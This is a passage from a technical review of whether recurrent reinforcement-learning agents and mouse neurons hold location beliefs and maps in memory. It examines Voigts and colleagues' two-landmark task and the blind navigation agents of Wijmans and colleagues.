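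Memory can also hold useful information without being trained by reward. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), agents solved the tested tasks with frozen recurrent networks, which the other layers learned to use as a memory. The history that the frozen networks happened to retain was evidently enough for these tasks.

In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) gave policies an explicit belief from a particle filter and varied only how they encoded it. Across eight tasks, an encoding that reconstructed the belief well was not necessarily a good input for control. This counts against treating mutual information as a measure of how useful a memory is. Training the encoder to predict a task-related label sometimes helped a lot, but it could do harm if the label discarded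 uncertainty that the agent needed in order to seek more information, a risk that also applies to merging by action.

### Later tests of reward-trained memory

Reward can teach an agent to track its position when the reward depends on that position. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes agents that had to stop in a reward zone on a linear track, sometimes with no cue marking the zone. They learned to find it from their movement speed, and still found it at speeds they hadn't met in training, so they weren't just counting time. Unlike the T-maze, this task requires the agent to use its position to decide when to stop. However, path integration from the start of the track would be enough, so the agent doesn't need a multimodal belief.

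*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a way to test whether a reward-trained agent's memory encodes its past and future positions, using a linear decoder. The decoder outputs coordinates, so it can't show two likely positions at once.

*Echo of Bayes* addresses the question more directly by decoding whole belief distributions from trained recurrent networks in two environments. The decoded distributions closely matched the correct ones. This result agrees with that of Lambrechts and colleagues and is more specific, because a distribution can be checked peak by peak. However, the decoders may have calculated the beliefs from a stored history.

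A network doesn't need an elaborate memory to hold a location belief when its moves are reliable. On the six-cell ring, each step carries the probability of one cell to the next, so the update in logarithms is

log b′(x′) = log b(x) + log O(o | x′) + constant

When moves always succeed, the memory only has to shift a list of log-probabilities and add the new evidence, which is a linear operation. If moves can fail, several old cells contribute to each new one, and their probabilities must be added before taking the logarithm, so the update is no longer linear. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* proves that a linear memory can reproduce the belief exactly, in this logarithmic form, when transitions are deterministic. It does not prove that an agent trained by reward will learn to do so.

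*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) found that training by reward often fails to teach agents to track state. The agents chose about half the symbols in a sequence that drove a hidden machine from state to state, and earned a reward only if the machine finished in an accepted state. They saw every symbol, so an agent with a good enough memory could have worked out the state exactly, as in the basic T-maze. With a weak learning algorithm, agents did no better than random play, and a decoder could not recover the state. With a stronger algorithm, agents reached 96% of the best possible reward on a three-state task, and the decoder did almost as well as it did for an agent trained on the true state. With eleven states, the decoder's advantage over guessing the most common state was only about a third as large as for an agent trained on the true state.

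These agents had the most trouble with machines in which no symbol leads two different states to the same next state. They failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 such machines, and usually earned little reward as well. Steps around the six-cell ring have this property, because the same step from two different cells always leads to two different cells. A wall removes it, because an agent at the wall and an agent one cell away can end up in the same cell when both step toward the wall. Allchin didn't test navigation, but his result suggests that agents trained only by reward may learn position more easily in a walled corridor than on a ring.

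## Two identical landmarks: a recurrent network and the mouse brain

Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information an agent's memory shares with the correct belief, but not whether the memory keeps the belief's separate peaks. Voigts and colleagues designed a task that depends on those peaks. They trained a recurrent network on a simplified version and recorded from neurons in mice solving the full one.

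The mice looked for water in a dark, round arena 50 cm across, with 16 identical ports spaced evenly around the wall. Two identical dots of light on the floor each marked a port, and only the port at dot b gave water. The shorter way around from dot a to dot b was always counterclockwise. A dot lit up only when the mouse came within about 10 cm, so the mouse never saw both at once. Between trials, the mouse chased other dots around the floor, and the experimenters rotated the two landmark dots and the rewarded port together by a random amount, so smells and other fixed cues were useless.

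Before meeting a landmark, an ideal observer doesn't know where it is around the ring. After meeting one, it must be at a or b. Counted in ports, its uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1 bit. The second landmark removes the last bit, because the direction and distance travelled since the first one show which it is. With landmarks 120° apart, as in one of the layouts used to test the network, there are four cases:

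| Direction travelled | Distance to the second landmark | Second landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Counterclockwise | 120° | b |
| Counterclockwise | 240° | a |
| Clockwise | 120° | a |
| Clockwise | 240° | b |

If the landmarks were exactly opposite each other, every distance would be 180° and no amount of walking could tell them apart.

### The network's inputs and outputs

Only the angle around the arena matters for telling the landmarks apart, so the network's environment is a circular track. A simulated animal starts at a random point and moves back and forth at varying speed for 10 seconds, divided into 100 steps. Each training trial has two, three or four identical landmarks at random positions at least 20° apart.

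The memory consists of 128 units, which the network updates at each step by

hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + c)

Here xₜ is the input, Wₓ and Wₕ are learned weights, and c is a learned offset. The tanh function squeezes each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1.

Ten input units carry a noisy signal of the animal's velocity. Another 70 are active only when the animal meets a landmark and for up to three steps afterwards. They supply a map of all the landmarks in the current layout but don't indicate which one the animal has just met. The network therefore doesn't have to discover the layout, but it does have to remember it after the signal ends.

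Each of the 70 output units has a preferred location z on the track. When the animal is at y, the training target for that unit is

exp[(cos(z − y) − 1) / 2σ²], with σ = 30°

The target is 1 for a unit whose preferred location is the animal's true location and decreases smoothly for units that prefer locations farther away on either side, so the targets form a bump. Voigts and colleagues trained the network on a million trials to reduce the squared error between its outputs and these targets.

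### Two peaks from the loss

Squared error again teaches the outputs an average, but here the network averages whole bumps instead of coordinates. If p(y) is the correct probability that the animal is at y, the best output for the unit at z is

o(z) = Σᵧ p(y) exp[(cos(z − y) − 1) / 2σ²]

If the animal is equally likely to be at either of two points 120° apart, the best output is about 0.53 at each point and 0.40 midway between them. The loss alone therefore produces two output peaks under this kind of ambiguity, provided the memory holds the information needed to place them.

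The bumps are so wide that two equally likely locations less than about 81° apart merge into one peak. With 80/20 odds, locations 120° apart still produce only one peak, with a shoulder on the side of the less likely location. A single output peak therefore doesn't prove that the network has settled on one location, and uneven odds would have to be inferred from the shape of the curve.

### Accuracy and the two maintained peaks

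Over 5,000 test trials, the network was as accurate as a near-optimal particle filter with 1,000 particles. It was more accurate than a single-hypothesis filter that started from an arbitrary guess and moved its estimate to the nearest landmark at every encounter. Kanitscheider and Fiete found the same ordering with their touch-only network.

Average error is not very informative about the ambiguous phase. Voigts and colleagues took the most active output unit as the network's estimate and the circular mean of the particles as the particle filter's. When two candidates 120° apart are equally likely, the mean is 60° from the true location. Picking one candidate gives an error of 0° half the time and 120° the other half, which also averages 60°. An agent that forgot one candidate would therefore have the same average error until it reached the next landmark.

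The activity of the output units was more informative. Before the first landmark, it showed no definite location. After the first landmark, it had two peaks, which both moved as the animal moved. Only one peak remained after the second landmark.

These peaks are better evidence of two stored hypotheses than the ones Guo and colleagues decoded in their identical hallways. A decoder can learn the positions of two fixed hallways and produce both peaks itself. Voigts and colleagues' network had to work in a new random layout on every trial, and the map signal ended a few steps after each encounter. If the memory had held only one possible location, the output units could not have placed the second peak correctly, so the memory must have carried both locations, or equivalent information, between landmarks.

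When the input also identified the landmark, the two-peaked state did not emerge. An ideal filter would have only one candidate position in that case, so training with this loss should not produce two peaks. The result also shows that the two peaks don't come from the network's architecture alone.

The experiment is a much weaker test of the relative odds of the peaks. In the layout with landmarks 120° apart, if the animal travels counterclockwise for 50° before it meets its first landmark, that landmark is equally likely to be a or b. If it travels 150° instead, the landmark must be a, because the animal would have passed a on the way to b. Apart from the effects of noise, the candidates that remain are always equally likely, so a network could do well here without being able to represent 80/20 odds. Both of the study's particle filters ignore what the animal can learn before the first landmark,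 so they perform slightly worse than the ideal filter.

A decoder could also use the network's hidden units to recover the circular variance of the particle filter's belief, which measures how widely the belief is spread around the ring. Like the covariances decoded from the touch-only network, this shows that the memory tracked how uncertain the location was, but it doesn't show whether the memory tracked how many peaks the belief had.

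Networks can learn to encode uncertainty even when their training targets aren't probabilities. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* describes networks whose hidden layers encoded uncertainty mainly in how few units responded in some tasks, and in the units' average activity in others.

Voigts and colleagues also trained a network without the map input. A single input unit signalled that the animal was at a landmark, and the network had to learn four fixed layouts with 2, 2, 3 and 4 landmarks. After the first encounter, up to 11 combinations of layout and landmark remain possible, rather than just a and b. The main findings also held for this network, but the accuracy comparison with the particle filter used the network that received the map.

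### How memory gives the landmark a meaning

Suppose the animal has met one landmark and is moving counterclockwise in the layout with landmarks 120° apart. The network's activity is in a region that represents having seen one landmark, and velocity input moves it through that region. If the next landmark appears after 120°, its input pushes the activity to the point for b on a ring of states, where each state represents a single location. If the landmark appears only after 240°, the activity has moved further through the one-landmark region, and the same input pushes it to the point for a.

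The tanh function makes this possible. The landmark adds the same Wₓx to the units' totals in both cases, so in a purely linear network it couldn't change how far apart the two memories were. With tanh, the effect depends on the unit's existing total. Adding 1 raises a unit from 0 to 0.76 if its total was 0, but only from 0.96 to 0.995 if its total was 2. The earlier path sets these totals, so it determines how much the landmark changes each unit.

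Not meeting a landmark is also evidence. If the animal started from a, it should meet b after moving 120° counterclockwise. If nothing appears there, it must have started from b and is now 240° counterclockwise from a. An ideal filter would therefore narrow the animal's position to one location well before the second landmark comes into view.

The network could narrow down its location in this way too. When the landmark is missing, nothing pushes the activity towards b, so it continues through the activity space towards the states from which a landmark will indicate a. Because no input signals the absence, the network can use it only by keeping track in memory of where a landmark was due.

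Voigts and colleagues built an enhanced particle filter with a similar ability. After the animal first encounters a landmark, the filter deletes any particle that reaches another landmark's position if the animal doesn't encounter a landmark at that moment. Their basic filter reweights its particles only when the animal encounters a landmark.

After the second landmark, the network behaved like a path integrator with a known position, and further landmarks didn't disturb its estimate. Mostly the same pairs of units tended to be active together before and after the ambiguity was resolved, so the network did not need a separate set of dynamics for each phase.

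### What the mouse recordings contained

Voigts and colleagues recorded 50 to 90 neurons at a time in the retrosplenial cortex of four mice. This brain area combines visual information with signals about position and self-motion. The main analyses used 16 sessions, and a session was included only if the mouse chose the correct port more often than a wrong one. A mouse that always went to the first dot it found would not reach that standard. Training to this level took about 30 to 40 days.

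A decoder could tell from the neurons' firing whether the mouse had seen no landmarks, one or two. It classified each of 486 trials without having trained on that trial. Most neurons carried information about both the number of landmarks seen and the mouse's location. However, the number of landmarks seen doesn't specify where the mouse might be, and a brain that stored only that number could not tell a from b.

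Voigts and colleagues addressed this by comparing 133 trials, selected by hand from six sessions, in which mice approached the second landmark along similar paths. The mice's views and movements around that moment were closely matched, but the landmark was a in some trials and b in others. Neural activity already differed between the two groups when the landmark became visible, and it still differed 200 milliseconds later. The neurons must therefore have carried information from earlier in the trial that could identify the landmark.

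A classifier could also use neural activity from the last five seconds before the second landmark appeared to predict, better than chance, whether the mouse's next port visit would be correct. This analysis used 11 sessions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect trials. Inattention could both change the activity and lead to mistakes, so the prediction alone doesn't prove that the activity represented a location.

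Two further results make the link to location more plausible. When the activity before landmark a was unusually close to the activity that normally preceded b, it tended to develop in a similar direction to the activity in b trials, and the reverse happened before b. Mistakes should arise this way if the mouse's brain used a mechanism like the network's. The activity did not predict correct choices in training sessions where the mice performed poorly, so the pattern seems to have developed as the mice learned the task.

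The neurons responded when the mouse reached a place where the second landmark could have been and found nothing there. But the mouse saw a bright dot in one group of trials and darkness in the other, which could account for the difference in activity, so Voigts and colleagues left these cases out of their main analysis.

To test causation, the researchers trained four mice on a simpler task and temporarily silenced the retrosplenial cortex with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The mice needed this area to combine a remembered position with visual landmarks, but not to search for a visible target when no memory was involved. This supports the idea that the area helps interpret landmarks. Because the task was different, the result doesn't establish that the area holds two possible locations at once.

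### Could a single guess solve the mouse task?

Voigts and colleagues conclude from the mice's success that the animals formed hypotheses and updated them until the second landmark. The mice needed to remember something about their path, but the spacing of the landmarks also made it possible to succeed while keeping only one location estimate.

By the end of training, the landmarks were four or five ports apart, which is 90° or 112.5°. Put a at 0° and b at 90°, and suppose a mouse assumes that the first landmark it meets is always a. If this is correct, the second landmark appears where the mouse expects b. If the first landmark was really b, the mouse will reach a when it estimates its position as 270°. That is 90° from a and 180° from b, so moving the estimate to the nearest landmark, a, corrects the error.

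Voigts and colleagues' single-hypothesis filter used the same rule. With accurate path integration, the rule always identifies the second landmark correctly if the spacing is below 120°. Above 120°, a wrong first guess leads to another wrong guess at every later landmark. When the network trained on layouts with two landmarks, their spacing was equally likely to be anything from 20° to 180°, so it exceeded 120° in 37.5% of those layouts. The nearest-landmark rule could also fail in the training layouts with three or four landmarks.

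The difference in neural activity before a and b doesn't rule out that the mice held only a single guess about their position either. In the 90° layout, a mouse that always assumed the first landmark it met was a would place itself near 90° just before meeting b, and near 270° just before meeting a. Its neural activity should differ between those cases even if it never considered an alternative.

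Placing the landmarks six or seven ports apart would make the nearest-landmark rule fail, but it wouldn't prove that the brain represented two separate locations, because the layout was the same in every trial. A mouse could store its displacement from the first landmark and apply a learned rule when it met the second. That displacement alone is enough to work out both possible locations, so an ordinary decoder could output two peaks. Varying the layout from trial to trial, as in the network's training, would make this explanation much less likely.

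### The match between network and brain

In both the network and the mouse recordings, Voigts and colleagues found that correlations between pairs of neurons were similar before and after the second landmark. The agreement between the two full sets of correlations was 0.73 in the network and a median of 0.74 in the mice. The activity in both also varied in relatively few independent ways, with an estimated dimension of about 3 in the network and 5.4 in the mice.

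The network and the mouse neurons differed in a way that bears more directly on the question of two hypotheses. During the ambiguous phase, many network units had two typical levels of activity at the same true location, depending on the trial. Averaging over trials made their activity seem to vary only weakly with location, although it was quite definite on each trial. Voigts and colleagues did not find this two-level pattern in the mouse neurons. The neurons' firing was more variable before the second landmark than after it, which could reflect uncertainty about location but could also have other causes.

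They decline to match particular states in the network with particular states in the brain, because the brain recordings varied more from trial to trial and included fewer cells. They also don't relate the network's wiring to the circuitry of the retrosplenial cortex. They conclude that the brain activity is "consistent with, and sufficient for" a similar mechanism, but don't claim that the computation happens only in this area.

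The recordings show that neurons retained information that could identify an ambiguous landmark. It is less certain that they represented both locations at once, and the network provides much better evidence on that point. MIT's news article about the study, *How the brain distinguishes between ambiguous hypotheses* (2025), goes further and describes the result as the first time anyone had seen neural activity patterns encoding simultaneous hypotheses in the brain. The scientific paper sometimes uses similarly strong language, including in its closing paragraph.

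### Two maps and a clear cue

Separate regions of activity can also arise in a network that is never uncertain. In *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023) trained a 248-unit network to track position on a ring while reporting which of two contexts applied. The network received its starting position, and a brief pulse signalled every change of context. After 300 steps, its average position error was 8.13°, and it always reported the correct context.

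The network's activity formed two rings, one for each context, with matching positions roughly aligned. When the context changed, the pulse moved the activity to the other ring without changing the position estimate. Low and colleagues call this context inference, but the network only had to remember the latest cue. An ideal filter would always have put all its probability on one context, so the two rings are separate maps and don't represent uncertainty about the context.

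Low and colleagues searched for states that the recurrent connections left almost unchanged, to see what the network would do without input. About 60% of the 988 states were on the rings, where activity could remain. The others lay between the rings and were unstable, so any small disturbance would send the activity towards one map or the other. This instability works well when the cue is clear, but if the two maps were equally likely, the network would need a stable state that represents the uncertainty. Low and colleagues suggest extending the task with noisy cues, which would test whether training can produce such a state.

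## Maps in the memory of blind navigation agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents that can't see, hear or feel anything but receive their exact position and heading, relative to where they started, at every step. The agents don't know the layout of the house, whereas Voigts and colleagues' mice knew their arena but not where in it they were. Two identical corridors have different coordinates, so the agents can't confuse them, and the correct belief about location in that frame is always a single point. The experiments can therefore show what an agent remembers about walls and doorways, but not whether its memory can hold two possible locations.

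### Reaching a goal without sight

In the PointGoal navigation task, an agent enters an unfamiliar house and receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The houses are 3D replicas of real buildings, 483 for training and 18 others for testing. At each step the agent moves forward 0.25 metres, turns 10° left or right, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. In the test episodes, obstacles make the shortest route at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal.

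The network is a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer, and nothing in its design is specific to maps. Each unit carries two numbers from step to step, so the memory holds 3,072 numbers. The inputs are the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and heading, its last action, and a signal that changes when the goal is less than half a metre away.

A correct stop earns a reward of 2.5. For every other action the reward is

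r = d(before) − d(after) − 0.001

where d is the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. A forward step along that route earns 0.249, and a step directly away from the goal loses 0.251. Because d depends on the true floor plan, the reward does carry information about layout during training. But the agent never receives the reward as an input, and there is no reward in the test houses, so this information can't enter its memory of a new house.

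The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of the test episodes. Their average SPL, which also takes account of how direct the route was, was 62.9 out of 100. For a single episode it is

SPL = 100 × S × d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest route and l is the distance the agent walked. An agent that walks 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 62.5.

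For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues tested a wall-following rule, the Bug algorithm. It heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, follows the wall to the other side, then heads for the goal again. The main difficulty is choosing which way to turn at the wall, so they used a version that always turned in the better direction. This version reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46.

The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, yet they found shorter routes than a rule that was given better information. This doesn't require a map of the house. After training in hundreds of buildings, an agent may have learned how far a wall usually runs before a doorway, or when to turn back.

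When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly the shortest route to every goal and didn't follow walls. It failed completely in new houses because it had stored one floor plan in its weights. The agents in the main experiment had to hold any information about a test house in their memory.

### Collisions and old information

The agents have no touch sensor, but they can infer a collision when they try to move forward and their position doesn't change as expected. A linear decoder predicted from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues compare these results with 50% for random guessing, although a decoder that always predicted "no collision" would beat 50% if collisions were uncommon.

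Every collision marks an obstacle at known coordinates, so an agent that remembered all its collisions could build a rough floor plan. But the decoder was used only to detect the latest collision, which an agent can identify from two position readings and its last action.

To find out how far back the useful information went, the researchers restarted the LSTM from a blank memory at each step and fed it only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal, probably because a single position reading can't show that a wall has stopped them. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agents travelled 89 metres on average.

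Cutting off an agent's history like this puts it in a situation it never met in training, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These did better than the cut-off agents, but even those with a limit of 256 steps, the largest that was practical to train, did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

So the agents rely on things that happened hundreds of steps earlier, which could be their own decisions rather than encounters with walls. For example, an agent that decided 600 steps ago to keep the wall on its left, and has done so ever since, depends on old information.

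### The memory transplant

The main experiment is based on one that Emil Menzel published in 1973, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. In Wijmans and colleagues' version, one agent walks from the start to the goal. A second agent of the same design then starts from the same place, with the first agent's final memory instead of a blank one, and walks to the same goal.

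The second agent trains separately, with the same kind of reward, and its training does not affect the first agent. It works much like a decoder that outputs a route. It can show that the memory contains information useful for getting around the house, but not that the first agent was using that information.

| Agent | Initial memory | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, all episodes | Blank | 62.9 |
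| First agent, successful episodes only | Blank | About 66 |
| Second agent | Blank | About 72 |
| Second agent | From an untrained network | About 72 |
| Second agent | From the first agent | 85.0 |

The increase from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates what the memory contributed. The researchers dropped episodes in which the first agent failed to reach the goal, because those episodes gave the second agent no completed trip to repeat. Failures score zero, so dropping them raises the first agent's own average to about 66. A second agent with a blank memory scored about 72, even though it had no more information about the house than the first agent had. The extra six points may come from training, since the second agent was trained only on trips that a first agent had completed.

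Every second agent has these same advantages, whatever its initial memory, so the fairer measure is the difference of about 13 points between the transplanted memory and the blank one. If every trip succeeded, that difference would shorten a typical walk to a goal 10 metres away from about 13.9 metres to 11.8. But some of the gain comes from a success rate about four points higher.

Wijmans and colleagues also call a blind agent's memories "as valuable as having vision", because the best sighted agents have an SPL of 84. The sighted agents, however, are seeing the house for the first time, whereas the second agent benefits from an earlier trip to the same goal.

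The memory from the untrained network came from moving a network with random weights along the first agent's path. It was no more useful than a blank memory, so training matters. But this is a weak control, because an LSTM with random weights typically keeps about half of each stored value from one step to the next, which leaves only about a thousandth after ten steps. The control shows that an untrained network forgets the trip, but not what form the trained network's memory of it takes.

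The memory probably doesn't store a list of moves, because the transplant helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start. It could store a short list of places to pass through, such as the coordinates of two doorways, which would work in both directions. If a second agent given only such a list also reached an SPL of 85, there would be no need to assume that the memory held anything richer.

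The second agents skipped some of the first agent's detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any stretch that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the episodes had at least one, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres. To measure how much of the detours the second agent skipped, they took the average distance from points on the first path to the second path, and subtracted the average distance from points on the second path to the first. The difference grows when only the first agent makes a detour. It was about 0.5 metres with the transplanted memory and between 0.21 and 0.25 metres with the two controls.

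The second agent also crossed floor that the first agent had not touched. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about unexplored space, for example that the agent can cross a room diagonally instead of going along two sides.

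A simpler explanation is that an agent that always knows its exact coordinates can walk straight from one remembered doorway to the next, which produces the diagonal without any inference about the room. Ants return almost directly after wandering in search of food, and the paper acknowledges that it is controversial whether insects have maps at all. The difference of 0.32 metres is also little more than one step.

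### Decoding a floor plan

The transplant shows that the memory helps, but not which walls it represents. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained a decoder to draw an occupancy map from the first agent's final memory. The map is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each with a probability that the agent could walk there. They tested the decoder on 5,000 episodes in houses that neither it nor the agent had encountered, and limited its predictions to within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

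The average IoU was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for the untrained network's. If the true floor covers 100 cells and the decoder marks 100 cells as floor, an IoU of 32.5% means that 49 of the marked cells are right, since the two sets share 49 of the 151 cells they cover together. An IoU of 12.5% means that about 22 are right.

The decoded maps often included walls that the blind agent had never reached and so couldn't have detected. When it had walked close to one wall, for instance, the decoder would draw a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. The decoder could have got the agent's path and the side on which it had bumped into something from the memory, and filled in the rest from what it had learned about corridors in the training houses. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs this knowledge of houses, and call the memory "necessary but not sufficient".

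The limit of 2.5 metres excludes distant rooms but still leaves a lot to infer, because the agent never entered most of the space within it. On a straight walk of 10 metres, the agent's body, which is 0.2 metres wide, passes over about 2 square metres of floor, while the area within 2.5 metres of the walk is about 70 square metres.

Both decoders had the same chance to learn about houses, so the 20-point difference between them must depend on the memory. But subtraction can't split the result into 12.5 points from knowledge of houses and 20 from memory, because information about typical corridor widths doesn't help the decoder much without information about where the agent walked.

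A better comparison would run the decoder on the agent's exact path and collisions instead of its memory. If the decoder produced better maps from the memory than from this raw record, the agent had probably done some of the inference itself, for example by storing the likely position of a corridor's second wall along with the position of the first.

The map's probabilities also don't measure how uncertain the agent is about the layout. The researchers weighted errors on blocked cells three times as heavily as errors on walkable cells in training, because the two types weren't equally common. On its own, this weighting would make a decoder output a 75% chance of an obstacle when the real chance was 50%. Like Moreno and colleagues' entropy map, the grid treats each cell separately, so it can't show that a doorway is at one end of a wall or the other but not both.

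The same decoder gave mixed results for agents with depth cameras, so learning to navigate doesn't automatically produce a memory from which a floor plan can be drawn.

### Detours that drop out of memory

Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, this decoder was off by 1.0 metre on average, against 3.2 metres for one given the memory from an unrelated trip. The first decoder was less accurate for positions on a detour. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what matters for reaching its goal.

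This is plausible, and it fits the selective forgetting that Lambrechts and colleagues found in agents trained by reward. An agent gains little from remembering the shape of a dead end it has left well behind. But the measure of error exaggerates how poorly the agent remembers detours. The researchers divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. An error of half a metre counts as 10% if the agent is now 5 metres away, and as 50% if it has come back to within a metre. Detours are loops, so they often bring the agent back near its earlier position.

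The second agent's shorter routes don't show whether its memory kept the detour either. An agent would walk past a dead end whether it had forgotten the place or remembered that it was a dead end. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter could send the second agent to a spot inside the detour. The agent's memory should help it get there much more if it kept the detour than if it dropped it.

Predictions of the agent's future position were better than chance ten steps ahead. Further ahead, they were badly wrong whenever the agent had to backtrack. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent wouldn't take a path if it knew it would have to turn round. The uncertainty here is about the layout, since the route ahead may be open or blocked. A good forecast would often have two peaks, one further on and one back the way the agent came, but the decoder gave only one set of coordinates.

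### What counts as a map

Wijmans and colleagues define a map as a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. Under this definition, the transplant is good evidence that the agent's memory contains a map. The memory holds information about a house the agent has just entered for the first time, and another agent can use that information to travel more directly in either direction.

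John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel set a stricter standard in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. By their definition, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where that place is. They also tie the term to a particular brain mechanism involving place cells. Wijmans and colleagues say their results don't fully meet this definition, and note that other researchers use the term more broadly.

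*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) still uses the stricter sense of "cognitive map", in which the map organises knowledge of an environment and of how actions lead from place to place, and supports both self-localisation and planning. The blind agents never have to localise themselves, because they receive a position reading.

Part of the dispute is only about what "map" means. Georgia Tech (2023) quotes Erik Wijmans as saying that "the result was mapping", which is fair if a map is anything that makes shortcuts possible. The more substantial question is whether the memory covers the house or just a route through it. The second agents travelled only between the two ends of the first agent's trip, so a remembered route would have served them nearly as well as a floor plan. A much better test would be to send them to other destinations that the first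 agent had passed.

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied an agent that sees only a three-by-three patch of a maze. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it goes back to the start but keeps its memory, which is something like a memory transplant within a single agent. Its routes become shorter from one attempt to the next. Disturbing the parts of its memory most closely related to the shape of its path doubled the length of its routes and halved its success rate.

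Jin and Jia's result provides evidence missing from the blind-agent study that an agent's own navigation depends on the particular contents an analysis found in its memory. But Jin and Jia chose those contents because they matched the agent's path, not the positions of the walls, so their result, like the blind-agent study, doesn't show whether the memory holds a route or a map.

### Making the location uncertain

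Wijmans and colleagues list several limits of their study: they did not test noisy movement, the agents' memory lasts only one short episode, and there is no full account of how the network builds or stores its map. The position sensor was also noise-free.

Noisy movement alone would not have made the agents uncertain of their location, so a test of location uncertainty has to remove the position reading or make it unreliable. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) describes a sighted agent whose camera and movements were noisy but whose position reading was exact, and it still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

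The task is much harder to learn without a position reading. According to *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021), ordinary reinforcement learning failed badly in this case, mainly because the agent didn't learn to keep track of where it was. Extra training targets, including the agent's own motion and the missing position reading, helped a sighted agent reach 75% success in a noise-free setting. But these targets are a problem for studying memory because they train the network to represent location directly, as Kanitscheider and Fiete did.

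Wijmans and colleagues ran one experiment without position readings, in which they trained second agents that could use only the transplanted memory and their own previous actions. These agents often succeeded on trips of up to about 5 metres. The return trip was easier because they could begin by turning round and walking forward.

Because every move was exact, an agent without position readings could track its location by path integration until it hit something. Without those readings it could not detect a collision, so after a possible one it should have been unsure how far it had gone, and therefore where it was. The experiment measured only how well the agents navigated. A natural next step would have been to decode a distribution over places from their memory after a possible collision.

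A test for separate peaks would also need an unknown starting position and places that feel the same to the agent. Suppose a second agent starts at the closed end of one of two straight corridors and is equally likely to be in either. Corridor A has room for 16 forward steps and corridor B for 24. The agent has no position reading but has a bump sensor, which registers 80% of collisions and never gives a false alarm.

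For the first 16 steps, the correct belief is 50/50. If the agent tries a 17th step and feels nothing, it is either in B or in A with a missed collision, and the probability of A falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.17

After another silent attempt, it falls to 0.04. A decoder with one output per cell could show whether the memory follows these odds. Training the agent in one fixed house would be best, so that only its location is uncertain. An agent that found its way from an unknown starting location would also satisfy the part of O'Keefe and Nadel's definition that the blind agents were never tested on.

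Studies from 2025 and 2026 make an agent's location less certain but don't measure whether its memory represents that uncertainty. *ERA* (2026) adds drift to the position readings of a system that searches houses for objects. At the highest noise level, the readings were off by an average of 0.96 metres and 11.4° by the end of an episode, and the system kept 95% of its original success rate. It may have tolerated the error without representing it.

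Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a real robot with a camera and noisy estimates of its own movement. They decoded a map of the robot's surroundings and its future position from its memory. They inferred that the robot corrects its predictions somewhat like a Kalman filter, which represents uncertainty with a single peak. The decoders didn't produce a distribution over possible locations.

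Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Where You Walk*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to explore mazes with position readings that were off by up to 0.20 metres. The maze cells were 2 metres wide, so such errors would rarely make one part of a maze look like another. The results are more relevant to the floor plans. An LSTM explored about as much of the maze as a grid memory, but only the grid memory allowed accurate reconstruction of the walls, even though both networks were also trained to predict the wall layout.

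This is a useful check on the idea that a recurrent network will form a map whenever it has to navigate. The robots could explore quite well by reacting to the walls around them, whereas the blind agents couldn't detect a wall until they hit it. Magnus and colleagues also updated their networks on stretches of only 20 steps, less than half a second of walking, while the blind agents trained on stretches of 256 steps and so had a better chance to learn what to remember for longer.

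## Maps and positions in the memory of agents that can see

The blind agents had to remember walls because they could find them only by bumping into them. A camera gives an agent much more information for building a map, but it also reduces the need to keep one, since the agent can look at a wall again when it needs to. It isn't obvious which effect should be stronger.

### Learning a layout by generating future views

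Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, asked whether a network that learns to generate future first-person images also learns a top-down map. Their recurrent network turns images and actions into a memory. A second network starts from that memory and steps forward in time, receiving the agent's later actions but no images. The model uses the second network's final state to predict what the agent will see.

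One argument is that a network trained to predict only the next image needs little memory. For example, an agent with a 60° field of view that turns 10° per step can already see five-sixths of its next view, but none of its view six steps later.

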